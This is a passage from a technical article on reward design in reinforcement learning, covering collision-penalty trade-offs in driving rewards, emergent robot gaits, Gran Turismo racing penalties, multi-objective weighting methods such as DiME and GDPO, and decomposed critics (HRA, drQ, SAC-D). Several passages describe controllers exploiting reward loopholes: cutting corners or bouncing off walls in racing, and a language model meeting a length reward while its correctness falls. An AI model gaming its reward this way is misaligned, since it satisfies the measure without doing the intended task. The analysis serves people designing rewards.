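The order of preference can also be misleading. In the ghost controller, normal pills rank above power pills, although each power pill earns five times as many points. Yet this controller can't eat any ghost without a power pill. The points for eating ghosts go to the ghost term, so a power pill can be essential to the plan and still contribute little through its own term. Septon and colleagues could not infer the priorities from the weights, so they determined them by watching each controller's Q-values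 and actions over several full games.

### How much progress pays for a crash

Weights do fix exchange rates between terms, and a designer can calculate these before training by dividing the points for one event by the points for another. In one reviewed reward for highway driving, a collision loses 10 points and overtaking another car earns 0.5, so twenty overtakes offset a collision. Driving at 80 km/h earns 1 point per step. At the 30 steps per second that Knox and colleagues assume, a third of a second at that speed, or about 7 metres of road, also offsets a collision. In CIRL, driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points per step, and less than 3 metres offsets hitting a vehicle.

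A crash usually ends the episode, so the controller loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards as well as the penalty itself. CARLA's term for collision damage subtracts at most 0.00002 points, equivalent to a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Yet a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route finishes 502 points behind one that arrives. Lost progress accounts for 500 of those points and leaving the lane for the other 2, with practically nothing coming from the damage term.

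To include these indirect effects, Knox and colleagues compare whole trips. They estimate the undiscounted return of a drive that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that reaches its destination. People would generally agree that staying parked is better than a certain crash. Nine of the ten reward functions allow the comparison, and seven of the nine give the drive that crashes a higher return than staying parked. In the CARLA example, the drive that crashes earns 501 points and the parked car earns 0.

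For the two reward functions that passed, they calculated how much risk the reward would accept. Let p be the chance that a drive succeeds. At the *indifference point*, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. The returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash, so a success is 1.8 points better than waiting and a crash is 9.1 points worse. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the car makes 9.1/1.8, or about five, successful crossings for each crash, which is a success probability of p = 0.83. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the car covers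 more than 0.11 km per collision.

The other, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has a much larger penalty, which grows with the square of the car's speed. It breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. (The article prints a crash return of −515.71 for this case, which doesn't fit its own result. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the distance per collision for American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. These figures rest on assumed route lengths, and one of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. But the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for any of the rewards to require safer driving than that of these drivers.

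By the same arithmetic, for the intersection reward to require about 2,000 km per collision, roughly the drunk teenager's level, the penalty for a crash would have to equal the reward from 100,000 successful crossings. The penalty would rise from 10 points to about 180,000. A critic trained on the sum would then have to predict values in the tens of thousands and still distinguish differences of 1 or 2 points.

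Penalties of this size may teach an untrained policy not to move. It crashes constantly at first, so staying still may be the best it can do for now, just as a large fall penalty can stop a walking robot from exploring. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the designer should solve it in training, for example by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the collision weight can start low and rise to its true value as the driving improves.

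### Gaits that nobody programmed

Designers sometimes get useful behaviour that they never described. In 2021, Fu, Kumar and colleagues, in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot of about 12 kg with a short reward function:

$$r = -20\,|v_x - v_{\text{target}}| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,P + 20\,v_{\text{target}}$$

Here v_x is the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed, ω the rate of turning and P the mechanical power of the twelve motors. The last term is a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. A speed error of 0.1 m/s reduces the reward by 2 points per step, the same as 50 watts of motor power.

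The bonus exactly cancels the penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot earns zero and one that moves at the target speed earns 20 times that speed, minus the energy penalty. This fits what happened in training, where the robot first learned to stand still and only later began to walk.

No term in the reward specifies the order in which the feet should touch the ground. Training at three target speeds with the same weights still produced three gaits, which transferred to the real robot. The table compares their energy use in simulation with that of a conventional controller for which engineers had set the gaits in advance.

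| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned gait | Energy per metre, preset gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all feet off the ground for part of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 |

Fu and colleagues then removed the energy term and trained again. All the resulting policies made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out a real robot's motors. This is good evidence that the energy term caused the natural gaits, because nothing else in the reward had changed. Training with the energy term also reduced torque, sudden changes in torque, foot slip and joint speed, which designers often penalise separately, although none of these was in the reward.

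The energy term alone was not enough to produce natural gaits. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs with the full reward ended in tilted, unstable gaits, and natural gaits appeared only after training on slightly uneven terrain. When Fu and colleagues tried to train one controller for all speeds at once, it learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, and it trotted at high speed even though that wastes energy. They got all three gaits into one controller by first training it to imitate the separate controllers for each gait. The reward determined which gait was best at each speed, but whether the robot found that gait depended on the terrain and the training method.

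### Penalties in racing

The obvious objective for a racing controller is a short lap time, but one number per lap is too little feedback to learn from. Designers reward progress along the track instead, and how they measure it affects the driving. Knox and colleagues describe a racing-game controller from 2018 whose reward fell with distance from the middle of the road. The car stayed near the middle, and its developers acknowledged that this kept it from taking the best racing line.

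Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* describes a different choice for Gran Turismo, a realistic racing video game. The reward for each 0.1-second step is the distance the car advances along the track's centre line, even when the car is not on that line. A car on the inside of a bend covers more of the centre line for each metre it drives, so this reward favours a racing line. It would also favour cutting across the grass, so the designers had to rule out corner-cutting separately.

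Another loophole was to bounce off a wall to get round a bend without braking enough. According to *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sports Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of research on an earlier controller for the game, the designers added a penalty for wall contact proportional to the car's kinetic energy. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, the penalty for touching a wall at 200 km/h is four times the penalty at 100 km/h. A fixed penalty would have been too small for fast impacts or too large for slow ones.

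Racing against other cars requires more terms. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presented a controller called GT Sophy. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race*, a summary of that work, lists rewards for distance travelled and for gaining ground on opponents, and penalties for skidding, touching a wall, leaving the course, losing ground and colliding with an opponent. It also lists further penalties for the kinds of collision in which the controller would typically be at fault, so those collisions are penalised twice. This overlap has a purpose, because a controller that avoided all contact equally might give way to any aggressive driver.

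GT Sophy set faster laps than three of the world's top players. That result reflects the whole weighted sum, so it is weaker evidence about any single penalty than the gait experiment, which left out one term and kept the rest the same. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) reports a later controller with different, vision-based inputs that consistently beats the built-in drivers of Gran Turismo 7.

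### Making the weights independent of scale

A designer who wants a weight to mean "this matters twice as much" has to remove the differences in scale first. The simplest way is to express each return as a fraction of the range seen so far. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, do this for a ground robot that has to search an area while staying out of sight:

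$$\bar r_i = \frac{R_i - R_i^{\min}}{R_i^{\max} - R_i^{\min} + \epsilon}$$

R_i is the return for objective i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They combine the fractions with a non-linear formula, but the scaling works for a weighted sum too.

Suppose a robot's return for progress has ranged from 0 to 500 during training, and its return for energy from −20 to 0. A fast gait scores (400, −15) and a slow one (300, −5). With equal weights on the raw returns, the fast gait scores higher, by 385 to 295. If each return is rescaled to a fraction of its range, the gaits score (0.80, 0.25) and (0.60, 0.75), and the slow gait scores higher, by 1.35 to 1.05. But if the robot had once thrashed about and scored −200 on energy, the energy fractions would be 0.925 and 0.975, and the fast gait would again score higher, by 1.725 to 1.575. One bad episode early in training can therefore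 reverse the choice without any change to the weights or the gaits.

Other methods adjust the scale at the point where the policy changes. They need a separate critic for each objective, since a critic trained on the sum has already mixed the scales. (A designer can also give one critic to a group of related terms, such as the two fuel terms in Lunar Lander, but the terms within a group still compete on their raw scales.) Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method of this type called DiME. For each objective k, it computes an improved policy that considers only that objective:

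$$q_k(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big)$$

This raises the probability of actions with a high Q_k. The temperature η_k controls how much. The algorithm sets η_k so that q_k differs from the current policy π by a fixed *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If all the values of Q_k become a thousand times larger, η_k does too, and q_k stays the same. DiME applies the weights only after this step, by training the new policy to match a weighted mixture of the improved policies.

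Suppose a car currently drives fast or carefully with equal probability. Driving fast scores 20 points more on progress, and driving carefully scores 0.2 points more on safety. A weighted sum of the two scores is higher for driving fast unless safety has at least 100 times the weight of progress. Now suppose each objective instead gets its own policy, at a KL divergence of 0.193 from the current one, which is enough to raise the probability of its preferred action from 50 to 80 per cent. The progress policy drives fast 80 per cent of the time and the safety policy 20 per cent. A mixture of the two policies with equal weights drives fast half the time. With weights of 0.3 for progress and 0.7 for safety, it does so 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 per cent of the time.

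MO-MPO, an earlier method that Abdolmaleki and colleagues use for comparison, has no such weights. The designer instead gives each objective its own limit on the KL divergence, with larger limits for more important objectives. If progress has a limit of 0.02 in the example, its improved policy drives fast only 60 per cent of the time. Averaging that with the safety policy's 20 per cent gives 40 per cent. An objective with a limit of zero has no influence. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that weights on a mixture are easier to interpret than limits on a divergence. They add that MO-MPO needs an update that meets each limit exactly, which many common training algorithms can't provide.

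All these methods discard the scale of each objective. That suits a designer whose units are arbitrary, but if both objectives were measured in money, 20 was worth a hundred times as much as 0.2, and driving fast was the right choice. The methods also give an objective the same influence even when all actions score almost the same on it, so small errors in the critic can move the policy as much as real differences would.

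### Language models trained with several rewards

Developers of language models now face the same problem, because they train a model to be correct and also, for example, brief and well formatted. Many use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and each gets a reward. The algorithm computes each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

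With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then normalise the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences in how much better one response is than another. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two responses per question. In one group, the responses have sums of 0 and 1. In another, they have sums of 0 and 2, because the better response earns both rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups.

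Their method, GDPO, changes the order of the steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group, which gives one advantage per reward.
2. Multiply these advantages by the weights and add them.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole training batch, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

Before the last step, the better response now has an advantage of 0.71 in the first group and 1.41 in the second.

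Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Every sum is 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. They count the nonzero advantages of the separate rewards as preserved information, but with equal weights these advantages cancel exactly when GDPO adds them. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have the same sum for every response, so GDPO restores less information in these cases than the example implies.

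Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also keep sums of 1 and 2 distinct. Liu and colleagues tried this on a task where a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to call external software correctly and in a required format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

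On mathematics, they trained three models to answer correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and tested each on five sets of problems. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. GDPO therefore improved compliance with the length limit more consistently than it improved accuracy. Later papers have adopted GDPO, including *APE* (2026) for improving prompts for image generators and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) for models that search for information.

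Normalising each reward does not turn its weight into a fixed priority, because the standard deviation depends on how often responses succeed. In a group of 16 where half are short enough, a response that is too long has a length advantage of about −0.97. If 15 of the 16 are short enough, the one that isn't has an advantage of −3.75, so the same failure counts almost four times as much when it is rare.

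Changing a weight can have little effect on behaviour. Liu and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, because writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. In a similar run, a smaller model reached a nearly full score for length within about 100 training steps while its correctness fell, much as the Pac-Man controller went for the plentiful pills. But an exactly optimal policy would also stay the same over a range of weights and then switch, so the small changes at 0.75 and 0.5 aren't enough to prove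 that difficulty was the cause.

When correctness and length have equal weights, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. The researchers therefore tried giving the length reward only to correct answers.

| Answer | Plain sum | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

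With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and its share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of its answers were too long. The weights also became more useful, because lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-long answers under both methods.

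## Learning a separate value estimate for each objective

Methods such as DiME need a separate critic for each objective. Separate critics are also necessary for working out how much of an action's predicted value comes from progress and how much from energy use.

Each critic learns partly from its own estimate of the rewards that will follow the next action. With several critics, the designer has to choose which next action each estimate assumes, because the objectives may favour different ones. A long stride may be best for progress and standing still best for saving energy, but the robot can only do one of them. Some choices of next action produce component values that don't describe the trained controller.

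### Three update rules

Suppose a controller takes action a in state s, receives a reward r_c for term c, and arrives in state s′. To keep the formulas short, let every weight be 1. The three main rules all move the component estimate Q_c(s, a) towards a target of the same form:

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')$$

They differ only in the next action a′.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, use the action that is best for that term alone:

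$$a' = \arg\max_a Q_c(s', a)$$

An older algorithm, SARSA, updates its value estimates using the action that the controller actually took next. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a controller from several learners, each with its own reward, and a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum of Q-values. They showed that the controller reaches the best policy for the summed reward if every learner uses SARSA, but generally doesn't if every learner looks ahead to its own best action. Van Seijen and colleagues knew of this result when they developed their method, HRA, and accepted a good but not optimal policy in exchange for faster learning.

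The third rule looks ahead to the action that is best for the sum:

$$a' = \arg\max_a \sum_k Q_k(s', a)$$

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call this decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). They adapted it from an algorithm for teams of agents to get component values that could explain a controller's choices.

To compare the rules, suppose a robot walks up to a junction and earns nothing on the way. Turning left earns gold worth 10 points, turning right earns a treasure worth 15, and either one ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. During training, the robot turns right on 90 per cent of its visits and left on the other 10 per cent to explore. The step that leads to the junction then has these average targets:

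| Next action the rule uses | At the junction | Gold | Treasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each term (HRA) | Left for gold, right for treasure | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Action taken (SARSA) | Right 90% of the time, left 10% | 0.9 | 12.15 | 13.05 |
| Best for the sum (drQ) | Right | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

After training, the robot always turns right, and only the last row describes what it will earn.

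### Why separate optima don't add up

The HRA total of 22.5 is too high because no robot can turn both ways. In general, adding up each term's maximum gives at least as much as the maximum of the sum:

$$\sum_c \max_a Q_c(s', a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_c Q_c(s', a)$$

The two sides are equal only when one action is best for every term. Otherwise HRA overestimates the value, and the error is largest in states where the best action differs between terms, which is where a good estimate of the trade-off matters most.

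The error can also stop the robot from acting. Suppose it can wait at the junction. Under HRA, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 for gold plus 0.9 × 15 for treasure, or 22.5, while turning right is worth 15. The robot waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and waits again, so it never earns anything. More training can't fix this, because both estimates are already exact. The error comes from adding the values of two different policies. After waiting one step, a robot pursuing only gold would earn 9, and one pursuing only treasure would earn 13.5.

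Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state an *attractor*. Their formal definition is that the best available total in the state is lower than the discounted sum of each term's own maximum:

$$\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s, a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_c \max_a Q_c(s, a)$$

At the junction, the condition holds because 15 < 0.9 × 25. They compare the problem to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical puzzle that starves because it can't decide between equally good options, food and drink. An attractor can occur even when one option is better. Here, the robot waits even though the treasure is worth 50% more than the gold.

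In another of their examples, a controller is in a grid with a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1 point. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, so HRA values it at γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall leaves the controller two steps from all three fruits, so HRA values it at 3γ². With a discount factor of 0.9, these values are 2.36 and 2.43, so the controller walks into the wall forever. Collecting all three fruits by the shortest route would earn a discounted total of about 1.88.

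A lower discount factor can remove attractors. At the junction, the robot stops waiting once the factor falls below 0.6. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every move can be undone, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement the limit is 1/3, and a reward ten steps away then counts for less than 0.002 per cent of its value. Few designers could accept a controller that discounts future rewards so heavily. There are also no attractors if no action is ever worse for any term than losing a turn. This condition can hold when the controller schedules jobs, since work on one job only delays the others, but it fails when a robot moves through space.

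### Values for a controller that still explores

The SARSA rule avoids this error because it updates every term's value estimate using the same next action. Its component values are correct for the policy that the controller follows during training. But that policy usually includes random actions, which designers usually switch off afterwards.

Suppose a robot walks beside a cliff, and a fall deducts 10 points. If it takes a random action 10 per cent of the time during training, and one of its four actions leads over the edge, each step beside the cliff has a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall. This lowers the cliff estimate by about 0.25 points per step. The trained robot never acts randomly, but the estimate still includes these falls, so someone comparing two routes would see a risk that no longer exists.

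Reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that explaining why the controller turned right requires an accurate value for turning left, which the controller can learn only by sometimes turning left.

### What the convergence theorem establishes

In the drQ rule, every term looks ahead to the same action, and that action has the highest total. If we add up the targets for all the terms, we therefore get the target of ordinary Q-learning, the standard method for a single reward:

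$$\sum_c \big[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a')\big] = r + \gamma \max_a Q(s', a)$$

Here r is the summed reward and Q the summed estimate. Known results about Q-learning then guarantee that Q converges to the right value. Laroche and colleagues had already used this argument for the same rule, which they call *empathic* planning. They proved that it leads to the best policy for the summed reward if every learner sees the full state.

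A correct total doesn't guarantee correct components. In the junction example, 0 for gold and 13.5 for treasure have the same total as 5 and 8.5, but the second pair would give a false explanation. The theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues covers the components too. It applies when the estimates are stored in a table with one entry for each term, state and action, and it requires two conditions that are standard for Q-learning:

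- The controller updates every state and action infinitely often.
- The learning rate α, the fraction of the gap to the target that each update closes, shrinks at a suitable speed. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can travel any distance, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that random fluctuations die out. A rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both requirements.

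Under these conditions, every component estimate converges with probability 1 to the true component value under the optimal policy.

The usual proof for Q-learning relies on each update being a *contraction*, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates. The drQ update isn't a contraction at first, because a small change in one term's estimate can change which action has the highest total, which can make every other term's target jump. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the update becomes a contraction after a finite number of steps. This makes sense because once the totals are accurate enough, the action with the highest total stops changing, and the rule then evaluates one fixed policy.

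The theorem assumes a single optimal policy. When two policies tie, as the brisk walk and the near standstill did at a weight of 4/11, their totals are equal but their components differ, so the component estimates have no single set of correct values to converge to. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, which real controllers need because they have too many states for a table. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the same rule to one such network, a deep Q-network (DQN), and tested it by experiment.

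### The Cliffworld test

Cliffworld is a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasures. It is simple enough that the researchers could calculate the exact component values for any policy and measure the error in the learned ones. A cliff is worth −10 points, gold 10, the upper treasure 1 and the lower treasure 15. The monster is worth −20 points in the paper's text but −2 in the caption of its map. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy avoids the monster and goes around and along a range of cliffs to the lower treasure.

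Juozapaitis and colleagues trained controllers with neural-network versions of all three rules and averaged the results over five runs. The networks had no hidden layers and received only the controller's position, so they worked much like tables. At regular points in training, the researchers compared the learned component values with the exact values for the current policy without its random actions, which they calculated from the known rules of the grid.

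The controllers learned the best policy with drQ and SARSA, and their average error fell almost to zero, but with HRA they never learned it and the error stayed large.

The cell directly below the treasure explains much of this failure. The correct action there is to move up, but the HRA controller kept moving right into the wall until the episode ran out of time. Its treasure estimates were close to those of the other methods, but its gold estimates were not. Moving up ends the episode, so no gold can follow. After any other action, a policy that sought only gold could still go back for the gold among the cliffs, and HRA's estimate included that gold in full. Its treasure estimate for moving right, meanwhile, assumed that the controller would move up at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a treasure worth 15 by one step lowers its value by only 0.15 points, so even a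 small gold estimate was enough to keep the controller from ever taking the treasure.

HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where its policy got steadily worse and the craft toppled over or flew out of view. Controllers trained with the other two rules landed safely.

These experiments are strong evidence against using HRA as a source of explanations, but they show little difference between the other two rules, SARSA and drQ. Falls caused by exploration should have affected the SARSA estimates, because the controllers still took random actions 10 per cent of the time at the end of training, but any effect was too small to show up clearly in the average error. The theoretical argument for drQ is therefore still stronger than the experimental one.

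### Continuous actions and SAC-D

HRA and drQ both have to find the best next action, which is easy when there are four. A walking robot's motor commands can take any value in a range, so it can't compare them all. An actor solves this problem by supplying the next action itself. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a general way to split the critic of such a method:

1. Give the critic's network one output for each reward term instead of a single output.
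2. Train each output with the method's usual update, using only that term's reward.
3. Add up the weighted outputs and train the actor on the total, as before.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied this to *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robots, and named the result SAC-D. The actor samples one next action from its current policy, and the value estimates for all the terms use that action. This is closest to the SARSA rule, except that the action comes from the current policy instead of the recording. SAC-D also has a small version of the SARSA problem. Its component values describe the policy with its randomness, but they tested their controllers without it, always using the mean of the actor's distribution.

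SAC also rewards unpredictable actions, so that the policy doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. The bonus is larger for policies with more *entropy*, a measure of randomness. SAC-D treats this bonus as an extra reward term with its own output, so the sum of the outputs still matches what the actor maximises:

$$r_{m+1} = -\gamma\,\alpha \log \pi(a'|s')$$

Here α sets the size of the bonus, and log π is very negative for improbable actions. (The paper prints the term without the minus sign, which doesn't match the target it gives for SAC.)

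A version with only these changes, which MacGlashan and colleagues call SAC-D-Naive, performed clearly worse than SAC. They found two causes.

The first lies in how SAC avoids overestimates. The actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates, including those that are high by mistake, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The naive version took the lower estimate for each term separately. Suppose the first critic predicts 12 for progress and −5 for energy, and the second predicts 9 and −3. Their totals are 7 and 6. Taking the lower value for each term gives 9 and −5, with a total of 4, which neither critic predicted. This error is in the opposite direction to HRA's, since a sum of minimums is never higher than the minimum of the sums. SAC-D instead uses all the outputs of the critic with the lower total, here 9 and −3.

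The second cause is that all the outputs share the same hidden layers. A change that improves the progress estimate can therefore worsen the energy estimate, and a term with very large errors can dominate every update. MacGlashan and colleagues address this with *conflict-averse gradient descent*, or CAGrad. A gradient is the direction of parameter change that alters an error fastest. Plain SAC-D averages the gradients of all the terms, while CAGrad looks near that average for the direction that most helps the worst-off term. In practice, it gave less weight to the terms with the largest errors.

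### Results on eight tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues compared all the versions with SAC on eight simulated tasks: Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, a harder Bipedal Walker with obstacles, and five with other bodies, including a humanoid and the four-legged Ant. They ran each method ten times on each task and kept the settings other researchers had published for SAC. This makes the test slightly harder for SAC-D, which might do better with settings of its own.

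Across all the tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, but its results varied more. The naive version was significantly worse. On the harder Bipedal Walker, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC, and it did so again when the researchers tied data collection and training together, which rules out timing differences as the cause. Predicting several related quantities may help a network learn useful features, but MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

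On Ant, SAC-D without CAGrad did much worse than all the other methods, including the naive version. The cause was that episodes rarely end early in failure, even when Ant is untrained, so the stored experience contains few examples of failure. When one does come up, the future total of every reward term becomes zero, and the critic's predictions are far off.

Splitting the reward makes such errors larger. Suppose the critic predicts 30 for progress and −20 for motor use, but the episode ends, so the correct value for both is 0. A single critic would predict a total of 10, giving a squared error of 100. The split critic has squared errors of 900 and 400, because the two predictions no longer partly cancel. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this explanation by training on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both SAC and SAC-D improved, the gap between them shrank greatly, and the large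 errors disappeared. CAGrad solved the problem on the original task by giving less weight to the terms with large errors.

CAGrad takes more computation, however, because it solves an extra optimisation problem at every training step. The researchers measured each method's speed on the harder Bipedal Walker, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Training steps per second | Time for a million steps |
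|---|---|---|
| SAC | 174 | 1.6 hours |
| SAC-D | 142 | 2.0 hours |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | 26 | 10.7 hours |

A faster solver might reduce the computation time. On most of the eight tasks, plain SAC-D performed about as well as SAC or only slightly worse, so a designer could start without CAGrad and watch for large critic errors. Given the result on Ant, the designer might first check how often episodes end early.

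### The case for separate learners

SAC-D's outputs all depend on the full state and on one shared policy. HRA's designers instead wanted to make learning easier, and argued that a reward term often depends on only a small part of the state. For example, the value of one fruit depends on where the player and that fruit are, so a learner that ignores everything else has much less to learn.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested this approach, which they call Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), on a 10 × 10 grid where a controller had to collect five fruits. The fruits could appear in ten places, so they split the reward into ten terms, one per place. HRA learned faster than a DQN that used an identical network but trained only on the summed reward. When they limited the input for each output to the player's position and that output's own fruit, HRA improved further, while the DQN with the same restricted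 network got worse.

HRA did best in this task with a different update rule, which averages over all possible next actions:

$$r_c + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{a'} Q_c(s', a')$$

This gives the value of acting at random after the current step. All the terms share this random policy, so their values add up exactly. At the junction, waiting is worth about 10.7 points, less than the 15 for turning right, so the robot takes the treasure. Laroche and colleagues prove that this rule never creates attractors. But the rule overstates danger, because a robot moving at random often falls off a bridge that a careful robot would cross easily. Its values also don't show what the trained controller will earn, since that controller doesn't act at random.

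The best-known result for HRA also used random-policy values. In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues trained a controller for the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man with a separate value for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The game has about 10⁷⁷ possible states. They replaced one large estimate with almost 1,800 small tables, each covering about a thousand states. Each table estimated the chance and speed of reaching one place in the maze. They multiplied a table's value by the points for the object at that place to get the object's component value.

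| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

A3C is a standard actor-critic method that learns from the total reward. It hardly improved when it was given the positions of the objects instead of the raw picture, so HRA's better input doesn't explain its lead. But HRA also had hand-built methods for exploring the maze and separate tables for each map. The fruit task is better evidence that splitting the reward helps, because the networks it compared were identical.

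The winning version didn't use a plain weighted sum either. With a fixed penalty of 1,000 points for ghosts, the score rose to about 10,000 and then fell. Once only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed them and the controller stayed away instead of finishing the level. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore rescaled the combined value of everything edible to between 0 and 1 at every step, and reduced the ghost multiplier to −10. The last pellet then counted as much as a maze full of pellets had before. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses decomposition to handle the game's wide range of rewards differently. One method it covers learns the logarithm of a value, which shrinks large differences, and splits the reward into positive and negative parts because negative numbers have no logarithm.

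To examine why separate learners might do well, Laroche and colleagues calculated the exact values of 1,000 positions in a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits and trained a network to reproduce them. The true values of the best policy would give better routes than the HRA values if the network could learn either perfectly. With only 1,000 examples, however, it learned the HRA values more easily, and more easily still with one output per fruit. A network can therefore behave worse when it learns the best policy's values inaccurately than when it learns the HRA values well.

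They then compared the rules in Pac-Boy, a maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. The player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for each contact with a ghost. Each fruit learner received as input only the player's position and whether its own fruit was still there.

| Next action | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each term | 0.9 | Player goes to the centre and stays there unless a ghost comes close |
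| Best for each term | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and slightly faster to train |
| Random | 0.9 | Rarely eats all the fruit |
| Best for the sum | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

The first row shows that attractors occur in practice as well as in constructed examples. The easy fix in the second row failed when the researchers added a little random noise to the rewards. At a discount factor of 0.4, a fruit five steps away is worth only 0.01 points, the same as the standard deviation of the weaker noise they tried, so the learners can't detect distant fruit. The rule that looks ahead to the best action for the sum did better even with ten times as much noise.

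That rule was not guaranteed to work here. A learner that sees only one fruit can't know which action has the highest total, because the total also depends on the other fruits and the ghosts, so it has to estimate the controller's next action from what it can see. Laroche and colleagues never saw this fail to converge, but the partial view introduces an approximation into the component values that a learner with the full state would avoid.

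Separate learners may also help a controller cope with change. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) compares two kinds of simulated agents that have to keep several bodily quantities in balance. One kind has a subagent for each need, and the other uses a single learner for all of them. The modular agents were much better at meeting their needs overall. This result supports splitting the learning for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show whether each subagent's values predict what the whole agent will do.

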